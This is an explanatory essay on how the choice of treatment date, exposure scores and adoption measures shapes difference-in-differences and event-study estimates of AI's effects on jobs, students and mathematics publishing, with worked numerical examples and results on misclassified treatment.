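# Choosing treatment dates in studies of harm from AI releases

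## What is a treatment date, and why does it decide the result?

A study's treatment date is the date from which researchers count a unit (a person, firm, occupation or place) as affected by a technology. Most studies of whether AI has harmed workers, students or online communities use 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and compare outcomes before and after. Researchers can date the same fall in young people's employment to spring 2022, November 2022 or 2024, and each date suggests a different cause.

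### Two groups and two periods

To measure how something affects employment, a researcher has to estimate what employment would have been without it, because nobody can observe this counterfactual. The difference-in-differences method bases the estimate on a comparison group. The researcher takes the change in employment over time in the affected group and subtracts the change in the comparison group.

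*Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025), a guide for practitioners, works through an example from US health policy. In 2014 some states expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, to cover more adults, and others did not. The outcome is deaths per 100,000 adults aged 20 to 64, weighted by population.

| | States that expanded in 2014 | States that had not expanded by 2019 | Gap |
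|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 322.7 | 376.4 | −53.7 |
| 2014 | 326.5 | 382.7 | −56.2 |
| Change | +3.7 | +6.3 | −2.6 |

(Rounding explains the small mismatches in the last digit.) Deaths rose in both groups. In a plain before-and-after comparison, Medicaid would appear to have caused 3.7 extra deaths. In a plain comparison of the two groups in 2014, it would appear to have prevented 56.2, but nearly all of that gap already existed in 2013. Difference-in-differences starts with the expanding states' 2013 level, 322.7, and adds the 6.3 rise in the other states to get a counterfactual of 329.0 for 2014. The actual figure was about 2.6 lower, which is the estimated effect.

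The step from 322.7 to 329.0 assumes parallel trends, which means that without the expansion, deaths in the two groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups can still differ in level, as these do by more than 50 deaths. No data can confirm the assumption directly, because we can't observe how deaths would have changed without the expansion in the group that had it.

Another assumption, which economists call "no anticipation", is that the treatment had not yet affected the 2013 figures. If people or hospitals began to change their behaviour when a state announced its expansion, then treatment began with the announcement, as Baker and colleagues point out. A researcher who still used 2013 as the untreated year would be subtracting part of the effect from the estimate.

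### From two periods to many

An event study is the same subtraction done once for every period. With data from 2009 to 2019, we take the gap between the two groups of states in each year and subtract the gap in 2013. This makes 2013 the reference period, and its estimate is zero by construction. The estimate for 2014 is −2.6, as in the table. The average over 2014 to 2019 is −0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.53 to 3.12, so we cannot tell from these data whether there was a modest effect or none. The estimates for the years before 2013 show pre-trends, which are differences in how the two groups were already moving before the treatment date.

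Estimates for later years depend more on the parallel trends assumption than estimates for early years. The assumption has to hold for only one year to estimate the 2014 effect, but in every year from 2014 to 2019 to estimate the 2019 effect. If a study of AI finds no effect in 2023 and a large one in 2026, the 2026 estimate likewise depends more on the assumption, because the two groups have had more time to diverge for some other reason.

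In practice researchers get these numbers from a regression. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, start from the standard form:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + βWᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is the outcome, such as the unemployment rate, in occupation i and month t, and εᵢₜ is what the model leaves unexplained. The fixed effect αᵢ is a constant for each occupation that absorbs its permanent differences from the others, and the fixed effect δₜ is a constant for each month that absorbs changes affecting all occupations equally. Wᵢₜ is 1 if the occupation is in the affected group and the month falls on or after the treatment date, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β is the estimated effect. With two groups and two periods, β equals the figure calculated by hand from a table like the one above, but the two can differ when units start treatment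 at different times. An event study replaces Wᵢₜ with a separate indicator for each month before and after the treatment date, except the reference month.

### Exposure scores

The Medicaid example includes a group that the treatment did not reach, which most AI studies lack. ChatGPT became available to people in every occupation on the same day, so there is no untreated group of American accountants to compare with the rest.

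Researchers work around this by ranking units by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation or task AI could do, or is observed to do. They compare units at the top of the ranking with those at the bottom. Chen and colleagues, for instance, score each occupation by the share of its tasks that appear in people's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and count occupations above the median as treated from the end of November 2022. They acknowledge that workers and firms adopted these tools gradually and unevenly, and they interpret their estimate as the response to the tools' availability.

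The scores differ in what they measure. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) describes two that recur in this literature. Eloundou and colleagues' score is theoretical. It counts a task fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and by half if that would need additional software. Anthropic's score adds observed use. It keeps only those theoretically feasible tasks for which people use Claude at work above some threshold, and gives full weight to use that automates the task and half weight to use that assists a person. A half weight therefore means something different in each score. The scores are also not independent, because Anthropic's uses Eloundou and colleagues' score to filter tasks.

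*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) averages a theoretical score within each of 22 broad occupation groups. The averages range from 0.069 for construction and extraction to 0.741 for computer and mathematical work.

Researchers have not settled how far to trust exposure scores. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, is fairly optimistic, noting that the Eloundou scores correlate very highly with how people in different occupations were using Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025. But that evidence supports only one set of scores, and many studies now use a language model to produce new ones. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* compares the scores that three leading models produced by applying the same rubric to the same tasks. Their mean exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and a county-level difference-in-differences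 estimate went from significantly negative to positive but insignificant depending on which model produced the scores. A wrong sign in such a study may therefore come from the exposure scores rather than the treatment date.

An exposure score also depends on when it was made. A score designed around the models of early 2023 ranks occupations by what those models could do. If a study keeps that score fixed, an occupation that only the models of 2025 could affect stays in the comparison group throughout. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, instead let the scores rise as AI improves. They find that among workers under 30, employment fell more in the occupations whose exposure rose more.

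### A relative effect, not a total one

When the treatment affects both groups, subtracting one group's change from the other's no longer gives the effect on either. Bonander (2026) shows this algebraically in *Heterogeneous Policy Effects in Comparative Case Studies with Treated-Unit Microdata*. Suppose both groups would have changed by the same amount, c, without the treatment. Each group then changes by c plus the treatment's effect on that group. Subtracting the less exposed group's change from the more exposed group's removes c, as intended, but leaves the difference between the two effects.

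Payroll data show how much room this leaves. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, report that between November 2022 and June 2026 employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the less exposed ones. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, hence their headline figure of a 19% shortfall. As a plain subtraction the difference is 21 percentage points. The authors call the pattern descriptive and do not present it as the effect of AI. Suppose, though, that AI was the only thing that set the two groups apart. The same two figures would still fit all of the following:

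| Change in both groups without AI | Effect of AI on more exposed jobs | Effect of AI on less exposed jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −21 | 0 | −21 |
| 0 | −11 | +10 | −21 |
| −11 | 0 | +21 | −21 |
| +15 | −26 | −5 | −21 |

In the first row, AI destroyed jobs for young people. In the third it created them, and in the fourth it did damage everywhere, part of which the method misses. No choice of treatment date can show which row is right, because that requires knowing c, the common change, and every version of the comparison cancels it.

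*Factorial Difference-in-Differences* (Xu, Zhao and Ding, 2024) shows that when an event reaches every unit, difference-in-differences estimates how much the event's effect differs between groups, assuming parallel trends and no anticipation. One of the paper's cases is the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1961, in which deaths rose sharply everywhere but rose less in counties with strong kinship networks. The method can estimate that difference, but not how many people the famine killed. Reading the estimate as the full effect on one group requires assuming that the event had no effect on the other. For AI, this means assuming no effect on less exposed jobs, which is perhaps acceptable for roofers if only direct use of the tools matters. It is harder to defend once young people who can't find office work start applying for other jobs, because AI then raises employment in the comparison group.

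Xu and colleagues caution that even a well-measured relative effect does not show that exposure is the reason for the difference, a point AI studies tend to overlook. Exposed occupations also employ more graduates and allow more remote work, and either trait might explain why they react differently.

Employment can fall in relative terms without falling in absolute terms. In US household survey data, Meng and Chen find that young people's employment in exposed jobs fell by about 12% relative to other jobs and to older workers, while the number of young people in the exposed jobs hardly changed. Conversely, a technology that cut employment equally in every occupation would not show up in any of these designs. Bonander's remedy is to take the average effect from a comparison with places the policy did not reach. Such places are scarce when a product is released nearly everywhere at once, so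 most of the AI literature can estimate only the relative effect.

### What the date does

The treatment date has three functions in such a study. The most visible is to sort periods into before and after, through the variable Wᵢₜ. Moving the first treated month from December 2022 to January 2024 shifts thirteen months from after to before. If exposed occupations fell behind in those months, the earlier date counts the loss as an effect of AI. With the later date, the loss lowers the baseline against which the researcher measures the effect.

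The treatment date also fixes the reference period, which can matter as much. In the Medicaid event study, the estimates for 2009 to 2012 average about +2.3 deaths relative to 2013. Using the mean of those four years as the reference would have lowered every later estimate by 2.3. The effect for 2014 would have gone from −2.6 to −4.9, and the six-year average from −0.7 to about −3.0. The right reference depends on how far back the two groups were moving in parallel. According to *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (Chen, Sant'Anna and Xie, 2025), the last period before treatment is the only reliable baseline if parallel trends are assumed only from the treatment date onwards. If the assumption also holds for earlier years, those years are valid baselines too, and combining them gives a more precise estimate.

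Finally, the date determines which other events fall in the treatment period. The monthly fixed effects remove a shock that affects all occupations equally, but not one that hits exposed occupations harder, and the method attributes any such shock after the date to AI. The rise in US interest rates is the obvious candidate. Frank and colleagues date its start to eight months before the release of ChatGPT. They find that a model of unemployment risk with a November 2022 treatment date estimates a large effect of AI exposure when it omits interest rates. With a treatment date in spring 2022, the first rate rises coincide with the supposed start of AI's effect. A November 2022 date puts some of the rate rises before treatment and some after, and a date in 2024 puts nearly all of them in the baseline.

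## Which event should count as the start of an AI shock?

Researchers studying AI can use any of several events as the treatment date, and the estimate means something different for each. A company releases a model to the public. Months later, it sells a version that businesses can connect to their own software. A particular firm may start paying for that version a year after that, and perhaps only a later model can do the work the firm wanted done.

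| Kind of date | Example | What a researcher estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Effect of the tool's availability, on users and non-users together |
| Access in a usable form | ChatGPT Enterprise, 28 August 2023 | Effect of being able to build the tool into one's work |
| Adoption | The month a firm starts paying for AI | Effect of use, on those who use it |
| Capability threshold | Coding agents, November 2025 | Effect of AI becoming able to do the task |

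A release date has the advantage that the firms and workers in the study don't choose it. Employers are also unlikely to have changed their hiring before ChatGPT's release, since even some of OpenAI's own staff didn't expect so many users so soon. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes an account in which some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and the tool reached a million users within five days. But we can infer little about use from a release date. ChatGPT began as a free research preview, and OpenAI (2022) warned that it sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

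Usable access may come much later than release. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that a consumer chatbot could not have led firms across the economy to replace junior staff within six months. Firms first needed security guarantees, a way to connect the model to their own systems, and people who knew how to do it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Enterprise* (2023), which promised companies encryption and no training on their data, appeared nine months after ChatGPT. Both authors work for Google, but their argument is persuasive for a bank's call centre. It is much less persuasive for freelance writers or students, who needed only a browser. Hiring can also respond to expectations, because a manager who thinks AI will soon do junior work can leave a vacancy unfilled without installing anything.

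Usable access can also differ between countries. When OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its developer interface in November 2021, developers in Cuba, Iran and Russia still could not use it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021). Such gaps can provide an untreated comparison group, which a worldwide release lacks, although Cuban programmers would probably be a poor comparison for American ones.

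Measuring from the date a firm adopts AI comes closest to what most people mean by the effect of AI, but firms choose when to adopt. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) dates adoption from firms' spending records and finds that US adopters were larger, more technical and already growing faster before they adopted. In a simple comparison of users with non-users, some of that growth would look like an effect of AI.

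Capability thresholds differ from task to task, and people often recognise them late. *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026) describes November 2025 as an inflection point, especially for coding. A blog post by sahilds1 (2026), *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes via Simon Willison*, quotes Willison's remark that it "took a little while for this to become clear". Dating a threshold in hindsight is risky because models improve so often that a researcher who already knows when employment fell can usually find some advance in about the right month. By late 2026 Willison had a post entitled "Three LLM inflection points in twelve months". A threshold date is more convincing if it comes from a test of the task itself, run by someone who had not looked at the outcome.

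### Intention-to-treat and the effect of use

Medical researchers use the term intention-to-treat effect for the effect of offering a treatment, averaged over everyone who got the offer. In a drug trial, they compare all the patients assigned to the drug with all those assigned to the placebo, including the ones who never took their pills. A study of AI that uses a release date likewise averages over users and non-users. If the tool affects only those who use it, then:

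effect of availability = share who adopt × average effect on adopters

Suppose 1,000 firms get access to a tool and 1,000 similar firms of the same size do not. After a year, employment has fallen by 2% in the firms with access, relative to the others, and 20% of the firms with access have adopted the tool. Those 200 adopters must account for the whole loss, so their employment fell by 2 / 0.20 = 10% on average. This calculation needs several assumptions:

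- The 2% has to be right. That requires parallel trends and no anticipation, and dividing by 0.20 makes any error five times as large.
- Access must affect a firm only through the firm's own use. Suppose the non-adopters lose customers to the adopters and cut employment by 1%. They then account for 0.8 points of the 2%, and the effect on adopters is 1.2 / 0.20 = 6%.
- Firms without access must not use the tool. If 5% of them get hold of it anyway, the divisor becomes 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, and we also have to assume that access never makes a firm less likely to use it.

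Even if all of this holds, the 10% applies only to firms that chose to adopt. The other 800 presumably had reasons not to, and the tool might affect them differently.

Studies that compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones are harder to interpret, because people in both groups use AI. Suppose 40% of workers in the exposed occupations use it and 15% in the others, and employment in the exposed occupations falls by 2% relative to the others. Dividing by the 25-point gap in use gives an effect of 8%. This is correct only if use has the same effect in both groups. If use cuts employment by 5% in the exposed occupations and has no effect elsewhere, the relative fall is also 0.40 × 5% = 2%, and dividing by the gap overestimates the 5% effect as 8%.

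A government that wants to know whether a release has hurt workers needs the effect of availability, while a firm deciding whether to adopt needs the effect of use. The effect of availability grows as adoption spreads, even if the tool never changes. If use cuts employment by 10%, availability cuts it by 0.5% when one firm in twenty has adopted and by 5% when half have. Most surveys are too small to detect a 0.5% drop. So a study that finds no effect in 2023 can be right about availability that year and still provide very little evidence about use.

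### From Copilot's preview to coding agents

For tools that write text and code, these dates can be far apart. GitHub (2021) announced a preview of Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, and GitHub (2022) announced its general release. OpenAI (2020) launched an interface that lets programmers build a language model into their own products, and OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for business customers*, reported that ChatGPT's model had become available through that interface, and Capelouto (2023), in *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*, covered the release of the next model two weeks later.

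| Date | Event | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2020 | OpenAI opens its developer interface with GPT-3 models | Members of a private beta |
| 29 June 2021 | GitHub previews Copilot | Programmers who got one of a limited number of places |
| 18 November 2021 | OpenAI drops the interface's waiting list | Developers in supported countries |
| 21 June 2022 | GitHub releases Copilot generally | Individual programmers, for $10 a month |
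| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | The public, free of charge |
| 1 March 2023 | OpenAI adds ChatGPT's model to the interface, as Kahn reports | Developers |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, as Capelouto reports | Paying ChatGPT subscribers |
| 28 August 2023 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Enterprise | Companies |
| November 2025 | Coding agents become good enough for real work, in Willison's judgement | Users of the leading models |

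GPT-4 had two access dates. Subscribers got it immediately, while developers had to join a waiting list, according to an announcement on OpenAI's forum.

Iscenko and Curto Millet write that OpenAI released its developer interface only on 1 March 2023, but the entries for 2020 and 2021 show that it was nearly three years old by then. More than 300 applications were already using it in March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). In March 2023, developers gained access to the model behind ChatGPT, at a tenth of the price of the GPT-3.5 models they could already use, according to OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*. That may well have mattered a great deal to firms, but the case for a March 2023 date then rests on price and quality rather than on developers first getting access to the interface.

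The early interface also matters for studies of students. Quizlet, a study app with more than 60 million student users, joined the private beta in 2020. When it introduced an AI tutor based on the newer model in March 2023, it had already used GPT-3 for vocabulary learning and practice tests. If a study of Quizlet's users set the treatment date at November 2022, the supposedly untreated years would include some AI.

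Programmers' baselines have the same problem on a larger scale. More than 1.2 million developers used Copilot during its preview, according to Silicon Republic's *GitHub’s code-writing AI is now available for all developers* (2022), so use began before the general release in June 2022. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 in even smaller steps. During 2022 it gave access first to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then to 1,000 more people a week, then, with a paid beta, to more than a million. It dropped the waiting list in September, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). A researcher studying online art communities could defend any of those steps as the treatment date.

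Behaviour may not change on any of the official dates. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not observe AI use directly, so looked for likely signs of it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick retries to fix bugs. Practice moved in this direction among people who joined the site over the years spanning the releases of Copilot and ChatGPT, but the timing did not cleanly match either release.

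### Restricted previews

A company can also give a model to a few organisations long before the public gets it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills. Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had by then found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. On 2 June, Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 in total, and extended access to about 150 more organisations.

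General release followed on 9 June, when Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced Fable 5, a model of the same class. To limit misuse in areas such as cybersecurity, Anthropic had an older model answer queries on some topics.

If a study of software security used the June release as its treatment date, its baseline would therefore include at least two months of intensive flaw-hunting. April is better, but comparing partners with everyone else would still misestimate the effect. When a partner fixes a flaw in a web browser, everyone who uses the browser benefits, including people who never had access to the model.

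### How many firms use AI?

A researcher who wants to turn an effect of availability into an effect of use has to know how many units have adopted. For firms in late 2025 and early 2026, published answers ran from 17% to 78%. Kharazian and colleagues collect the main ones:

| Survey | Share using AI | What the share describes |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% | Firms using AI in any business function |
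| Census supplement, November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | Firms using AI in at least one business function |
| The same supplement, weighted by employment | 32% | Employment in firms that use AI |
| Senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | about 69% | Firms actively using AI, according to their executives |
| US executives, Atlanta Federal Reserve, November 2025 | about 78% | The same, for the US |

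Much of the spread comes from what each survey counts. In the Census Bureau's firm-weighted figure, a plumber with two employees counts as much as a national bank. Weighting by employment raises the share from 18% to 32% because larger firms are more likely to use AI. Kharazian and colleagues add that executive surveys capture broad use across an organisation and rely more on people who know about the whole firm, while the Census figures are sensitive to wording and to who responds. Their own measure counts only firms that pay for AI, so it misses staff who use free tools. These differences may not explain the whole gap between 32% and 78%.

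Looser definitions of adoption give even stranger contrasts. In August 2023 OpenAI wrote that teams in more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies had adopted ChatGPT. According to a footnote, this was the share of companies with accounts registered to a corporate email address, so one employee's account was enough for a company to count. Iscenko and Curto Millet report that in the last quarter of that year, fewer than 6% of firms with 250 or more employees told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services.

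The estimated effect of use depends directly on which survey we choose. A 2% effect of availability becomes about 11% if we divide by 0.18, 6% if we divide by 0.32 and 2.6% if we divide by 0.78. When the outcome is the number of jobs, the employment-weighted share is the better match because the firm-weighted share gives small firms too much weight.

A researcher also cannot take an adoption date directly from the Census series. For most of the period, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. In November 2025, the same month that Willison picks out for coding agents, it broadened the question to cover use in any business function. The reported share could therefore have risen that month without any firm changing what it did.

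### Mathematics papers, 2022 to 2026

The choice of event matters a great deal in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026). Nee, Zhong and Ni count the papers listed each month on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before journals review it, to see whether the number has grown faster in mathematics than in other fields.

They use synthetic control, which here compares mathematics with a weighted average of 18 other subject archives, mostly in physics. They choose the weights so that the average follows mathematics as closely as possible up to December 2025, then use the average after that date to estimate how many papers mathematics would have had if it had kept moving with the other fields. The estimate for January to August 2026 is 42,113 papers. The actual number was 47,127, which is 11.9% more.

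The gaps for the earlier years are tiny, partly because Nee and colleagues chose the weights to make them small. As a fairer test, they also refit the weights using only data from before each year and compared each prediction with data from that year's first eight months.

| Year | Gap with weights fitted through 2025 | Gap when the fit stops before that year (January–August) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −0.2% | |
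| 2023 | +0.7% | +1.1% |
| 2024 | +1.6% | +1.9% |
| 2025 | −1.9% | −6.6% |
| 2026 | | +11.9% |

Suppose a researcher had used November 2022 as the treatment date. The 2023 test, which is fitted through December 2022, is close to that study and gives a gap of 1.1%. With the weights fitted through 2025, the actual and synthetic totals for 2023 to 2025 differ by only 79 papers out of more than 155,000. The researcher would have concluded that generative AI had no effect on mathematics beyond any effect it had on other fields. Including the first eight months of 2026 raises the average gap since January 2023 to about 2.6%, which doesn't match the gap in any of those years.

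Without a comparison group, the same date gives a very different estimate. Nee and colleagues also extrapolate mathematics' own trend from January 2018 to November 2022, and the 2026 count is 36.8% above it. If the trend starts in 2020 instead, the excess is 62.1%. Much of this excess comes from growth across the whole site, where submissions rose 26.8% in a year.

The 11.9% estimate is suggestive but not secure. It stays between 9.6% and 14.9% across the other comparison groups and starting years that tracked mathematics well. Nee and colleagues also treated each of the other archives as if it were the affected one. Of the 15 archives that qualified, mathematics still had the largest break relative to its earlier fit, which gives a probability of 1 in 15 (0.067). But the method's prediction was off by 6.6% in 2025, when nobody suspected a break. With only the six non-physics archives for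 comparison, the estimate ranges from −3.4% to 11.3%, although those versions tracked mathematics poorly and Nee and colleagues set them aside. The site also tightened its rules on who may submit in late 2025 and January 2026, which may have changed the number or timing of papers. Finally, Nee and colleagues set out to study a surge that was already visible in the raw counts, so they did not choose 2026 independently of the outcome.

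Other changes in 2026 fit an AI explanation. Single-author papers rose by 54.7% from the year before, and the number of authors with ten or more papers in eight months rose from 107 to 289. But Nee and colleagues cannot say why an AI effect would have been delayed. Mathematicians may have spent three years learning to work with tools like ChatGPT, in which case its release in November 2022 is a sound start date for a slow effect. Or the models may have become useful for mathematical research only around the end of 2025, which would make ChatGPT's release the wrong event. Nee and colleagues propose estimating AI's contribution directly by linking individual papers to their authors' disclosures of AI use.

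## What happens to the estimate when the date is wrong or the effect builds slowly?

November 2022 may be the right treatment date for mathematics papers, with an effect that builds slowly, or it may be about three years too early. An invented example shows how a wrong date or a slow effect changes an estimate.

Suppose a researcher follows employment in exposed and less exposed occupations for twelve quarters. The gap between the two groups is 0 in quarters 1 to 6, and AI starts to affect it in quarter 7. The difference-in-differences estimate is the average gap from the treatment date onwards minus the average gap before it.

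If the effect is a step, the gap drops to −3 in quarter 7 and stays there. The right date gives an estimate of −3. A date two quarters late puts quarters 7 and 8 in the baseline, whose average becomes (2 × −3) / 8 = −0.75, so the estimate is −3 + 0.75 = −2.25. A date two quarters early keeps the effect out of the baseline, but two of the eight quarters counted as treated come before the effect starts, so the estimate is (6 × −3) / 8 = −2.25.

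If the effect is a ramp, the gap falls by 1 each quarter, from −1 in quarter 7 to −6 in quarter 12, and the same two errors have opposite results:

| Treatment date | Step: after | Step: before | Step: estimate | Ramp: after | Ramp: before | Ramp: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 5 (early) | −2.25 | 0 | −2.25 | −2.625 | 0 | −2.625 |
| Quarter 7 (right) | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3.5 | 0 | −3.5 |
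| Quarter 9 (late) | −3 | −0.75 | −2.25 | −4.5 | −0.375 | −4.125 |

A late date moves the earliest affected quarters from the "after" average into the baseline. With a step, the remaining quarters still average −3, so the estimate shrinks only because the baseline now includes affected quarters. With a ramp, the quarters that move have the smallest effects. Without them, the "after" average goes from −3.5 to −4.5, while the baseline falls by only 0.375, so the estimate grows in size to −4.125. This matches neither the average effect since AI arrived (−3.5) nor the average effect in quarters 9 to 12 (−4.5).

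A late date can even reverse the sign of the estimate. Suppose firms overreact at first, so that the gap is −6 in quarters 7 and 8 and −1 from then on. AI reduces employment in every quarter from quarter 7, by 2.67 on average. But a researcher who uses quarter 9 as the treatment date includes the two −6 quarters in the pre-treatment average, gets −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5, and concludes that AI created jobs.

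An early date is less dangerous than a late one. If the groups would have moved in parallel without AI, the only bias comes from including quarters with no effect, which pulls the average towards zero. An early date also lengthens the treatment period, so more unrelated shocks can occur during it.

### The reference period in an event study

An event study has only one period as its baseline, so if AI had already affected the reference period, every coefficient shifts by the same amount. With a date of quarter 9, the reference period is quarter 8:

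| Quarter | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, right date | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 |
| Ramp, date two quarters late | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| Step, right date | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Step, date two quarters late | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The late date hides the whole step. All the coefficients after the date are zero, and the only sign of the effect is a +3 in each of the first six quarters. A reader might take this for a failure of parallel trends and reject a study whose only fault is its date. (Tests of pre-trends look for exactly this kind of pattern.)

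Setting the treatment date too early does not bias the coefficients. If the reference period is quarter 4, the coefficients for quarters 5 and 6 are zero and the later ones are correct, so a reader can see when the effect began.

### Fitting a ramp

Researchers who expect gradual adoption often use a ramp specification. They replace the variable that switches from 0 to 1 with one that is 0 before the treatment date and then counts 1, 2, 3 and so on. The coefficient β is the change per quarter, and multiplying it by the number of quarters gives the total change.

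On the ramp data above, the right date gives the correct slope of −1, a date two quarters late gives −1.5, and a date two quarters early gives −0.73. The implied total by quarter 12 hardly changes. It is 4 × −1.5 = −6 with the late date and 8 × −0.73 = −5.8 with the early one, against a true −6. The fitted line reaches roughly the same low point over fewer quarters with the late date and more with the early one, so a wrong date changes the slope much more than the total.

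A ramp specification also produces a ramp when the true effect is a step. Fitted to the step data with the right date, it estimates a steady fall of 0.58 a quarter, reaching −3.5 by quarter 12, although nothing changed after quarter 7.

### General results on misclassified treatment

Econometricians treat a wrong date as one kind of misclassification, in which the data label some treated observations as untreated or the reverse. Negi and Negi (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment*, derive what this does with two groups and two periods:

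estimate = true effect × (share truly treated among those labelled treated − share truly treated among those labelled untreated) + difference in underlying trends between the labelled groups

Suppose 90% of the firms labelled as AI users do use AI, and so do 15% of those labelled as non-users, perhaps because their staff have free accounts. If AI cuts employment by 4%, the first part of the formula gives −4% × (0.90 − 0.15) = −3%. This shrinking towards zero is called attenuation.

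The trend term can be more damaging. Even if users and non-users as a whole have parallel trends, the users who pay for AI, and so appear in the records, may have been growing faster than those who rely on free tools. If the labelled users would have grown 4 points more than the labelled non-users without AI, the estimate becomes −3 + 4 = +1, which has the wrong sign.

Denteh and Kédagni (2022), in *Misclassification in Difference-in-Differences Models*, show that the estimate can have the wrong sign even when the labelled groups have parallel trends. The estimate then equals one term minus another. The first term is the effect on correctly labelled treated units, multiplied by their share of the units labelled treated. The second is the effect on treated units mislabelled as untreated, multiplied by their share of the units labelled untreated. The same arithmetic applies to mislabelled quarters.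 For the ramp with a late date, it gives (−4.5 × 1) − (−1.5 × 2/8) = −4.125, as in the table.

The size of the error depends on which units are mislabelled. In Denteh and Kédagni's simulations, the true effect is always 3. When they mislabelled 20% of units regardless of effect size, the estimate was 1.8. When they mislabelled the 20% with the largest effects, it was 0.2, and when they mislabelled the 30% with the largest effects, it was −0.8. A treatment date that is too early causes only one kind of mistake, which is labelling untreated units as treated. When that is the only mistake, the estimate always shrinks toward zero but keeps its sign.

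If labelling errors are unrelated to the size of the effect, a researcher can bound the true effect. Denteh and Kédagni add the error rate among units labelled treated to the rate among those labelled untreated, and call the largest plausible sum λ. The true effect then lies between the estimate and the estimate divided by 1 − λ.

They apply this to a Brazilian law that secured municipalities' control of water and sanitation services. Politicians proposed it in 2005 and Congress passed it in January 2007. The original study, by Kresch, used 2005 because the bill's likely passage may have changed investment early. Denteh and Kédagni re-estimate it with both dates and set λ at 2/7, for two doubtful years out of seven:

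| Investment (thousand reais) | 2005 date | 2007 date | Bounds from the 2005 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,226 | 3,288 | 3,226 to 4,517 |
| Loans and debt | 2,121 | 2,274 | 2,121 to 2,970 |
| Water | 870 | 788 | 870 to 1,217 |
| Sewers | 1,895 | 2,025 | 1,895 to 2,653 |

The date makes little difference here, and of the seven kinds of investment they examine, only water has a 2007 estimate outside the bounds.

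Denteh and Kédagni think errors caused by uncertain timing are likely to be unrelated to the effect. I would not expect this to hold for AI, because if adoption is gradual, the misdated periods are the ones with the smallest effects. In the ramp example with a late date, λ is 2/8, so the bounds run from −4.125 to −5.5 and exclude the true average of −3.5.

### When units start at different times

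Augustin, Gutknecht and Liu (2025), in *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation*, extend the analysis to staggered adoption, in which units start treatment at different times. They consider units that start one period before their recorded date. The usual estimator compares units at their recorded start with units not yet recorded as treated. Early starters contaminate both groups, because some units in the first group were already treated in their baseline period, and some in the second, recorded as starting next period, have already started.

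In the simplest case, the effect is a constant Δ, a share p of the switching units started before their recorded date, and the comparison units are untreated. The estimate is then Δ(1 − p). If AI cuts a firm's employment by 3% and 30% of adopting firms started using it a quarter before the records show, the estimate is −3% × 0.7 = −2.1%. More data do not reduce the bias. In simulations with an average effect of 4 and half the groups starting early, the usual estimator was too low by about 2.3 with either 100 or 600 groups.

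Augustin and colleagues correct the estimate by adding two terms. The first is the switching units' relative change over the previous period, which moves the baseline back to a time before any unit had started. The second is an estimate of the early effect on the comparison units, which they get by comparing units about to start with units that stay untreated for longer. This gives the effect at the recorded start. To estimate the effect at the true start, they also work out the share of units that began early, using units already being treated as a further comparison.

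The corrections need more assumptions than an ordinary study:

- Units start early by a known number of periods (one, in the main version), and the records are right at all other times.
- Units that the records show as never treated really are untreated.
- Early starters get the full effect at once. A firm that tries AI on a few tasks before adopting it fully does not fit.
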